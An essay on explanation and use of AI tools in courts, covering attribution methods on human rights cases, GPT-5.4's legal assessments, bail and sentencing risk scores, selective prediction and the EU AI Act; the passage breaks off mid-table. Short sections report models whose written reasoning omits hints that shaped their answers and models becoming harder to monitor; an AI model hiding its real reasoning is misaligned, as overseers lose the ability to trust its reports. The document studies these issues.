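Attribution methods divide a model's score among the words of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a widely used one, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A language model represents a text as a list of numbers, x. The method compares x with a baseline, x′, that contains no information, such as a list of zeros. If F is the model's score, the attribution for the i-th number is

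attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the blank baseline to the full text. At each point, the expression in square brackets measures how much the score would rise if xᵢ increased slightly. The integral averages these slopes, and the method multiplies the average by the total change in xᵢ. A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers that represent it.

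The averaging matters because a score can reach a ceiling. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If x is 2, a small change in x makes no difference to the score, so a method that used only the slope at that point would give x an attribution of 0. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

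The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's score for the text and its score for the baseline. If a blank text scores 0.05 and the case scores 0.75, the attributions total 0.70. There is more than one reasonable way to divide that total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, which are 1 and 3 in the case and 0 in the baseline. Integrated gradients credits the whole score to the smaller number, while a rival method, based on economic work on cost sharing, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. A party who asked which fact had raised a score could therefore get different answers from two methods that both worked correctly.

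The results on human rights cases are poor. Xu and colleagues found that the best agreement on VECHR between integrated gradients and the passages a lawyer marked was a kappa of 0.11. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* applies two methods for extracting fragments of text to a model trained to identify violations, and has a lawyer judge the fragments. MaRC searches for fragments that preserve the model's prediction when kept and weaken it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most.

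MaRC did well on the faithfulness tests, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency, where 1 is best, compared with 0.25 for random fragments and 0.26 for integrated gradients. This result is less impressive than it looks because MaRC optimises much the same thing that the test measures. On a different test, which deletes words and retrains the model, neither MaRC nor ISR came first.

The lawyer judged whether the fragments from each of ten cases supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. MaRC's fragments did neither in seven cases, and ISR's did neither in nine. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based". A second lawyer, who marked the same cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events. These passages were more useful than MaRC's fragments, although they contained fewer words in total.

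Ten cases and one judge are not much evidence, and the settings for ISR encouraged very short fragments. But the fragments may still show something about how the model worked. In the one case for which the paper prints ISR's full output, more than half of the 25 fragments include a paragraph number. If the model used the numbering, as earlier models of Strasbourg cases did, some of the fragments that look useless correctly showed that it was relying on legally irrelevant text. This is only a possibility, because ISR's sufficiency score was close to random.

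Good explanations are not evidence of equal treatment either. The method El Kacemi and colleagues used against stereotypes did not narrow the gaps between groups, and it made the highlighted words less sufficient in all five training runs. Pairing the words at random also made them less sufficient, so the type of training caused the drop, not anything to do with stereotypes. A court that wants to know whether a model treats groups equally has to measure that separately.

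### Training a model to select paragraphs

Whole paragraphs are easier to read than scattered words, and a model can learn to choose them as part of its task. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, used 11,000 Strasbourg cases to train models that identify which articles an applicant had relied on. Each model gives every paragraph of the facts a score between 0 and 1, discards those that score 0.5 or less, and classifies the case from the rest. In principle the selected paragraphs must be faithful, since the classification uses only them.

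Without further constraints, a model could simply select everything. The researchers therefore tried four constraints, each of which adds a penalty during training:

- Sparsity penalises the model for missing a target share of paragraphs, which they set at 30 per cent. The penalty is |T − (1/N)Σzᵢ|, where T is the target, N is the number of paragraphs, and zᵢ is 1 if the model selects paragraph i and 0 if it does not. A model that selected 20 paragraphs out of 40 would have a penalty of 0.2.
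- Continuity favours neighbouring paragraphs. Earlier researchers had used it to stop models from picking isolated words, but it did not help here, because each paragraph makes sense by itself.
- Comprehensiveness requires the selected paragraphs to support the right answer better than the rejected ones do.
- Singularity, which was new, requires them to do better than a random selection as well. A selection can beat its own leftovers and still omit something important.

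The version with sparsity and singularity worked best. It reached a micro-F1 of 70.5 using only its selected paragraphs, against 73.7 for a model that used the whole text. It still reached 55.9 using only the paragraphs it had rejected, compared with about 31 for random guessing, so those paragraphs also contained a lot of relevant information. The selection was not completely faithful either. The model let paragraphs influence one another before it discarded any, so information from a rejected paragraph could remain in a selected one.

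To test whether the selections made legal sense, the researchers compared the models' most confident choices with the paragraphs an expert had marked as relevant in 50 cases. The average match was 53.6 per cent, against 35.1 per cent for random choice. This somewhat understates the quality of the selections, because the expert thought that part of the marked text would often be enough to justify an allegation. But some choices were plainly wrong. The models tended to treat any mention of a medical examination as support for a complaint of ill-treatment, even without concrete evidence of ill-treatment.

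This task was also easier than deciding a case. Recognising that a description of a police beating will lead to an Article 3 complaint requires less legal reasoning than deciding whether the state is responsible.

### Experts who disagree

All these comparisons treat one expert's markings as the correct explanation. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *From Dissonance to Insights* by asking two specialists in human rights law to mark the same 40 Strasbourg cases. For each article the applicant had invoked, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Earlier studies had told experts the outcome and asked them to justify it, which is awkward for an expert who disagrees.

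The cases produced 76 case-article pairs. Agreement between the experts was low, with an average kappa of 0.24. Kappa exceeded 0.4 for only 13 pairs and was below zero for three.

Part of the disagreement came from missing information. HUDOC's record of the applicants' complaints was incomplete in about a quarter of the sampled cases, usually because it left out secondary complaints. The researchers added the missing complaints by hand but did not tell the experts which complaints were secondary. Average agreement was 0.09 on the added complaints and 0.28 on the others. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, which contains several distinct rights, and for cases with more paragraphs. Better instructions might have helped with all of these problems.

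Some disagreement would probably remain, because the Convention is abstract and two lawyers can reach the same result by different legal routes. They can also highlight the same sentence for different reasons, which a comparison of highlighted words would count as agreement. Surprisingly, the experts agreed more on cases that had divided the Strasbourg judges. The researchers suggest that the law on those points may have settled since.

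The six models in the study had average kappas between 0.09 and 0.12 with the two experts. The experts' agreement with each other was also low, at 0.24, so the models reached a little under half the level of a second lawyer. More worryingly, better classification did not bring better reasons. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised micro-F1 from about 66 to 74 but left their agreement with the experts almost unchanged.

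If specialists disagree this much, no single set of highlights can be the correct explanation. A court should ask instead whether the law allows the reason and the case file supports it. Two lawyers might prefer different paragraphs about a prisoner's illness, but neither would accept a paragraph number as a reason. This standard is harder to turn into a score, since someone has to judge each explanation.

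### Reasons in ordinary language

A language model can produce an explanation that looks like part of a judgment, with legal tests, precedents and a conclusion. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought. These steps can help the model reach the answer, but they can also merely justify an answer it would have given anyway. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints in a question. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models often did not mention them in their written reasoning.

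Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the law a model cites affects its verdict. They described a case and asked the model whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life. They then asked whether the same facts violated Article 3, on inhuman treatment. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, for example, a lawyer might well find a violation of Article 8 but would struggle to find one of Article 3.

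The models nearly always named the article in the question, as their instructions required. But the verdict changed in only 31 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts, so some of the other changes were probably noise.

The findings are weaker than the paper's title suggests. As Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged verdict is not always a mistake, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. Half of the 30 cases in each sample were negative, so even a perfect model would have kept the same answer in many of them. The models were also fairly small and had public weights. Still, the study shows that a correct citation is poor evidence that the cited law determined the result.

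*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested whether models' explanations of their answers helped other models predict what the first models would do, and on average they did. Explanations from leading models misled every predictor about 7 per cent of the time, and those from two small models about 15 per cent. The results varied a lot between tasks, so a court would need to run such a test on its own kind of case.

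### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

The closest look at a recent model's legal reasoning is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, from August 2026. Raina and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. The task was to write a legal assessment and determine whether the state had violated Article 10.

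The Court normally decides such cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt left the model to work out its own approach. Another gave it the four steps, as written by a legal expert. A third had it derive the steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10.

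Three senior law students rated the assessments for 22 cases, comparing them with the Court's own reasoning:

| | No method given | Expert's steps | Court's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four steps present | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Comprehensiveness, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| Accuracy of the outcome | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would also have an accuracy of 0.77. The best result in the table gets only one more case right. The expert's steps raised the rating of the reasoning by half a point but did not improve the outcomes. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the students marked the assessments against the same four steps the expert had given the model.

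As printed in the paper, the last step of the expert's prompt reverses the outcomes, telling the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary. GPT-5.4 matched the Court in 17 cases with this prompt, so it probably either received a correct version or did not follow the reversed instruction. The accuracy figure for this prompt deserves some caution until somebody checks which happened.

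Across all the rated assessments, comprehensiveness had almost no correlation with a correct outcome (r = 0.08). The average rating was 4.27 when the model agreed with the Court and 4.20 when it did not. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a bad proxy for the quality of reasoning. The general point seems right, but a study of 22 cases could easily miss a modest link. The ratings were also so noisy that they would correlate weakly with almost anything. Most were close to the top of the scale, and although the students were usually within a point of one another, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09.

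The model's mistakes are more informative than the averages. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison had withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had posted to him. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding should have ended the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model moved on to the next step without clearly making it. It also gave weight to a lower court's ruling that Türkiye's Constitutional Court had not upheld. The Strasbourg Court treated lawfulness as settled because the parties did not dispute it, which was information the model did not have. On necessity, the model missed the practical point, accepted by the Court, that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages.

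GPT-5.4 never cited a paragraph that did not exist, and it found most of the facts the Court relied on. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case where the Court cited 13. A judge who skimmed such an assessment would see the right headings and genuine references, and might not notice that the part on proportionality was thin.

A court also could not safely leave the checking to another model. The researchers asked three leading models to rate the same assessments. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their ratings for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). The students' inconsistency may explain part of the weak correlation, but the result does not justify replacing them with models.

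This is a small study of one article and one model. OpenAI and other companies have since released much stronger models, which may well reason better about proportionality but will not necessarily be easier to check. GPT-5.4 used between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens of internal reasoning per case on average. OpenAI charged for these tokens but did not show them, so the written assessment may leave out the reasoning that determined the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

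### Models built on legal factors

An older approach avoids the problem by writing the legal reasons into the program. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) used the Court's published guides to build a model of Article 6, which covers fair trials. The model is a tree with the verdict at the top, followed by the legal issues and then the factors that help to resolve each issue. The bottom level consists of questions that a lawyer can answer from the file, such as whether the authorities prevented the defendant from seeing a lawyer.

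The program passes the answers up the tree according to fixed rules. For example, it classes a hearing as "fair and public" only if the hearing took place in public and within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal, and if the parties had equal opportunities, access to a court and legal certainty. It prints its conclusion at every branch. This explanation uses terms that lawyers already use, and it is faithful by design because the program prints the rules that produced the result.

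The program gave the right outcome in 29 of 30 new cases. The researchers could trace its one error, in *Karanović v Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to a single factor that they had entered wrongly. They compare this 97 per cent accuracy with the 84 per cent that Aletras and colleagues' text-based model reached on Article 6 cases.

That comparison is unfair to the text-based model, which had to work from the words of the case. For the other program, people read published judgments and entered the factors by hand, which was most of the difficult work. Deciding whether a trial took an unreasonable time, for example, is often the whole dispute. The program also defaults to "no violation" unless a factor indicates a violation, which helps to explain why it got all 15 no-violation cases right.

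The same team built a tool that advises applicants on whether the Court will accept their case. If a user answers that the applicant is not a person, a group of people or a legal entity, the tool explains that the applicant cannot bring a case, so the application is inadmissible. Fourteen lawyers who work with the Court tried it, and most found its explanations adequate, though one wanted references to the leading cases.

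Rules are also easier to update than a trained model. The paper describes a six-month time limit for applications. The limit is now four months, and a programmer could correct it without changing the rest of the tree. A model trained on old judgments has to learn any change from new cases. Collenette and colleagues cite the forecasting website *JURI SAYS*, whose overall accuracy on new cases had fallen to 59 per cent by July 2022.

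A similar tree for vulnerability would be harder to write because the Court has never defined the concept and has treated similar applicants differently. Its lower branches could still contain useful questions, such as whether the applicant is in detention, has a serious illness or depends on the authorities for care. Collenette and colleagues hope that machine learning will eventually answer such questions from the text, so that the rules can be used to combine the answers.

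Such a hybrid would have some of the problems of both approaches. If a model answered each of ten questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right in about 60 per cent of cases (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In *Karanović*, one wrong answer was enough to change the outcome. But a lawyer could check ten short answers against the file in a few minutes, and an applicant could dispute any one of them.

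## What happens when a judge sees the model's output?

A model that treats groups equally can still contribute to unequal decisions, because the judge decides how to use its output. The judge may ignore the output, follow it despite contrary evidence (a tendency psychologists call automation bias), or follow it for some people and not for others.

The best field evidence on how judges react comes from American risk scores.

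### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person may leave on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or must first deposit cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, the county let researchers test whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changes these decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020) describes the method. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner a printout with the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation, while odd-numbered cases were decided without it. Nobody could choose a case number, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

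*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses an interim analysis of 1,891 cases to compare the decisions in both groups with the PSA's recommendations. The last three rows below are calculated from its counts.

| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
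| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail imposed, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In the trial's own table, decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases where the commissioner saw it and 70 per cent where the commissioner did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the field instead gives 70 per cent as the rate for judges who saw it. Most of the agreement therefore did not result from seeing the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a net change of about one decision in eighteen, and raised kappa from about 0.30 to 0.43. The changes went in both directions, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

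Such advice can matter in close cases. The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for attacking his fiancée. The commissioner called it "a close call", followed the PSA and released him on a signature bond.

Whether the changed decisions were better is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way round this. They count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and the records show how many of those there were. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and the records cannot show that. But thanks to the random assignment, the share of people who would behave well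 on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these people receives either a signature bond or cash bail. If one group has more of them on signature bonds, it must have correspondingly fewer on cash bail, so:

change in error rate = change in share (signature bond, new crime) − change in share (signature bond, no new crime)

The counts published by Imai and colleagues allow a rough calculation of the change in the error rate. With the printout, the share of people who received a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent, while the share who received one and did not commit a new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. The error rate therefore fell by just under two percentage points, but with samples of this size the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of more than five.

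Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and adjusted for differences between the cases. They found no significant change in errors about new crime, new violent crime or missed court dates, overall or by race or sex. The rough calculation shows that a trial of this size could miss an improvement of several points, so the interim result does not prove that the printout was useless.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the full period and two years of follow-up, and it makes a large benefit less likely. The printout clearly influenced commissioners. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond with the printout and 58 per cent without it. But 28 per cent of people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in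 the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, or respond to the bail decision in some similar way. If so, even perfect advice could have prevented misconduct by only about that share of people. The trial was therefore a hard test of whether advice can reduce crime, but a fairer test of whether the PSA would keep people out of jail, which it did not do.

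Imai and colleagues also saw hints that commissioners used the scores differently for men and women. The printout seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for high-risk men, widening an existing gap. This may have been chance, since the data included only 400 women and the later analysis found no significant difference in errors between the sexes. The PSA does not use sex as an input, but that could not prevent such a pattern, because commissioners know the defendant's sex.

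### Selective departures in Virginia

Virginia's courts provide stronger evidence that judges follow advice more for some people than for others. In the early 2000s, the state began scoring people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. A low score led to a recommendation that the judge consider diversion, Virginia's term for an alternative to jail or prison. Judges were free to disregard the recommendation.

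Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. In their 2019 working paper of the same title, they isolated the effect of the advice by comparing people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a diversion recommendation. These people were nearly identical in risk, but those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

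Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Incarceration fell for people with low scores, but people with higher scores got longer sentences than before, so total incarceration stayed about the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges considered blame, which the score did not measure. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score considerably. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less culpable and may grow out of crime. Judges diverted defendants under 23 about 6 to 7 points more often than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. The law allows a judge to consider blame as well as danger, so such a departure is not a failure to understand the risk, and a tool that predicts only danger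 cannot settle the sentence. If judges had always followed the tool, the gap in incarceration between young and older defendants would have shifted against the young by 15 points, rather than the actual 4.

The pattern by race is harder to defend. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the study compares defendants sentenced in 2003 and 2004 who had the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. After allowing for differences in age, sex, marital status and employment, Black defendants' sentences were about 12 per cent longer than other defendants'. Women's sentences were about 12 per cent shorter than men's, and young defendants' were about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants'. Some of the racial gap could reflect details of the offences that the data do not record. But the gap is 27 per cent when controlling only for the risk score and these personal characteristics, and some of it remains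 after using the guidelines to account for the seriousness of the case.

Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants before risk scores were introduced. Stevenson and Doleac detected no statewide change in the racial gap afterwards, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Among the half of judges who responded most strongly to a low-risk recommendation, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences lengthened by about 17 per cent. The incarceration result is only weakly significant and the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that getting judges to rely more on a score will not necessarily make them more even-handed. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more often lenient despite a high score when the defendant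 was white.

A larger study had a similar finding on race but was more favourable to the tool. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges declined it more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms were a month longer on average than those of similar white defendants. Ho also found that the recommendations reduced the gap between men and women.

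About 14 per cent of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with about 26 per cent when the judge incarcerated them anyway. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending, but the comparison does not establish this, because a judge may have rejected the advice when something in the file, such as a threat to a witness, made the defendant look dangerous. In that case, the higher reoffending rate would show that the judge had assessed the risk correctly.

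Virginia's judges also had reason to doubt the scores. The area under the curve, the chance that the tool ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender, was only 0.58 for this group of offenders. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, including race, and it reached 0.59, so the formula's simplicity was not the main problem. In one survey, only half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The tool's influence seems to have declined over time.

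### When a judge improves on a score

Overriding a score makes sense if the judge has relevant information that the score doesn't reflect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a test of this by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025) studied 62 American judges. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could compare judges who had received similar defendants. Some judges made better pretrial release decisions than the algorithm recommended.

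To find out why, Angelova and colleagues searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The sample was small, at 62 judges. To identify its own better judges, a court would need to record each departure from the algorithm's advice and the reason for it.

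Laboratory studies also find that people make limited use of algorithmic advice. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's alone. These participants were mostly members of the public without a judge's training or responsibility.

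Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies linked the tools to somewhat less incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The conclusion about modest effects seems sound, but the one about over-reliance needs qualifying because frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias. A commissioner who rejects a quarter of the recommendations could still be accepting the wrong ones. To detect that, researchers must check whether people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a version of this check in Dane County and found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made commissioners better at overriding it correctly.

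### From risk scores to text classifiers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left case classification out of their review, and several differences make it risky to apply their conclusions to a model that reads case files. In Dane County, the commissioner saw every defendant, whatever the score, and two lawyers argued about the decision. But when a registry uses a model to find vulnerable applicants, the lawyer may see only the cases it flags. In that case, someone will see the applicants the model flagged wrongly but not the vulnerable ones it missed.

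Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are vulnerable. The model flags 200 people, 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, and misses the other 40 vulnerable applicants. A lawyer who checks the flags without error removes all 40 false ones, which raises precision from 80 to 100 per cent but leaves recall at 80 per cent. If the lawyer wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct flags, recall drops to 72 per cent. A review limited to flagged cases cannot find anyone the model missed, and it may lose some whom the model found.

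The remedy is to have people read some of the unflagged files. In this example, 5 per cent of the 800 unflagged applicants are vulnerable, so a random sample of 100 would contain about five vulnerable people. Finding five would be consistent with a total of anywhere from about 13 to 90 missed people among the 800. A court that wanted a narrower estimate would have to read more files or pool samples over several months.

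Feedback is also weaker. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may eventually hear about it, but if a registry overlooks a vulnerable prisoner, the lawyers and developers may never find out, so they can't learn from the mistake.

Other differences could increase reliance on a text classifier. Judges in Virginia had little to lose by ignoring a score that was barely better than chance, and they disagreed with its treatment of young people. A good language model would be right far more often, and lawyers would probably support the aim of finding vulnerable applicants. They would therefore have better reasons to trust the model, but less practice at catching its errors. Someone who has confirmed 50 correct flags in a row may not read the next file very closely. Written reasons could increase reliance further, because a model can imitate the form of a judgment well.

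A lawyer can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but nobody can check a risk score this way. If the output points to a paragraph about a prisoner's seizures, the lawyer can see whether that paragraph exists. This only helps if the lawyer has time to look, and courts are most likely to buy sorting software when they have too many cases. Research on automation bias suggests that workload also affects how people respond to machine advice.

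### Letting the model abstain

Developers can set a classifier to abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person, an approach known as selective prediction. This requires a measure of confidence and a minimum level below which the model gives no answer. For a yes-or-no label, the simplest measure is the larger of the model's score and one minus that score. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 therefore both give a confidence of 0.95, the first for "yes" and the second for "no".

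In the earlier example of the prisoner with epilepsy, the model scored his application at 0.41, below the threshold of 0.50, and did not flag it. Its confidence in that decision was only 0.59. If the registry had required a confidence above 0.70, the model would have abstained on every score from 0.30 to 0.70, and a lawyer would have read his application.

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its risk is 5 per cent. If it would have got 60 of the other 200 wrong, answering every case would have doubled the error rate to 10 per cent. A higher minimum confidence usually lowers risk but leaves more work for people. The gain depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. A model that is equally confident in its right and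 wrong answers would abstain more or less at random.

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 11,000 Strasbourg cases in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*. In the first of three tasks, the models had to identify which Convention articles the applicants had invoked. In the other two, they had to identify which articles the Court found the state had violated, once with and once without being told which ones the applicants had invoked. The researchers tried 80 combinations of language model, training method and confidence measure on each task.

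The larger model was more accurate but was often overconfident. A court that chose a model for its accuracy might therefore get one whose confidence is a poorer guide to which cases are doubtful. Training on a broad mix of legal texts helped more than focusing on the Strasbourg Court's own documents. It also helped to penalise a model during training whenever it was more confident about a case that was hard for it than about an easier one.

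The most reliable confidence measures came from Monte Carlo dropout. This technique runs the same case through the model many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures confidence by the average score or by how much the scores vary. If a prisoner's application scored 0.41, 0.39 and 0.43 on three runs, the result would be fairly stable. If it scored 0.10, 0.75 and 0.38, the average would be the same, but the score would depend heavily on which parts of the network were active. The repeated runs take more computing time and require access to the inside of the model, which a court that rents a commercial language model will not normally have.

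Santosh and colleagues evaluated the models but not the people who would take over the difficult cases. Abstention also catches only errors made with low confidence. A model that has learned to treat short applications as weak, for example, could misjudge them with high confidence. The registry would therefore still need to read a sample of the high-confidence cases. It should also compare the share of cases the model answers across groups, because a person will eventually read the cases it leaves unanswered but may not read the others.

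A court can also show the output only in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that it would have been best to show commissioners the PSA only for people who had fairly high scores for both new crime and missed court dates, as well as a warning for violent crime. Even this rule would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA, so choosing the right cases could not make up for the tool's weakness.

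### Showing the output second

Another possibility is to ask judges for a provisional view before they see the model's output. The main argument for this is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one encounters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which anchoring affected professional judges. A judge who first reads the file and writes "vulnerable, because of his epilepsy and isolation" can then weigh a contrary output against that view and the reasons for it.

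A judge who has written down an answer may also make the opposite error and dismiss a good objection from the model. The same review lists experiments showing confirmation bias in legal decisions, the tendency to favour evidence that supports a view one already holds. The experiment in which people changed only 7 per cent of their predictions suggests that advice given at this stage may have little effect. That would be an advantage if the tool were weak, but it would waste much of the benefit of a strong one unless the judge had to give a reason for rejecting the output. Ho similarly suggests that judges in Virginia could pause and reconsider whenever they depart from the advice.

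Whichever bias is stronger, recording judges' views both before and after they see the output also lets the court count how often the output changed a decision, in which direction and for which groups. In Dane County, it took a randomised trial to discover that commissioners would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway.

This order suits decisions where the judge must read the file anyway. It does not suit sorting, because a registry that asked a lawyer to assess every application first would not need the model. For sorting, the court could instead ask lawyers to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the flags, then compare their answers with the model's.

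## What does the law require of these tools?

Courts that test a classifier or record how judges use it mostly do so voluntarily. In the European Union, the AI Act will require many of these practices from 2 December 2027, and data protection law already limits automated decisions. Most of the other rules written for courts are guidance.

A national court in an EU country might use a company's software to help manage asylum appeals. The software would read each file and flag appellants who seem vulnerable, for example because they describe torture or have a serious illness. The registry would schedule flagged appeals earlier, and judges would see the flag with the file. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the provider and the court is the deployer, and each has duties.

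### Is the classifier high-risk?

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 8(a) covers software meant to help judges with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a particular case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, cites the risks of bias, error and opacity. It excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

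The court might argue that deciding the order of hearings is ancillary too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this only in part. Under the draft, a system that assigns cases to judges by workload or specialisation is ancillary, but it might not be if it also assesses something about the individual case, such as whether the hearing should be public. None of the draft's examples for courts concerns urgency. But treating a man's account of torture as a reason to hear his appeal sooner means interpreting the facts, so the classifier probably falls under point 8(a).

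A system can be high-risk without recommending a decision. Having a lawyer check each flag makes no difference at this stage, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

Asylum also has its own entry in Annex III, point 7(c), which covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and related complaints. The European Commission counts courts hearing asylum appeals among those authorities. The entry concerns whether a person qualifies for protection, so a flag that only changed the date of a hearing might fall outside it. A flag that a judge saw while assessing the appellant's credibility would probably be covered.

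The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. There is no formal timetable for adopting it, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The exemption and the profiling exception

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk category if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for a later assessment. The provider decides whether the system qualifies and does not need anyone's approval, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

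The company in the example would probably call its classifier a narrow procedural tool, because the Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. Under the Commission's draft, sorting into neutral categories qualifies, but giving documents scores, rankings or labels such as "useful" and "less useful" does not. The table applies the draft's examples to software for the asylum court. The same examples appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

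| What the software does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
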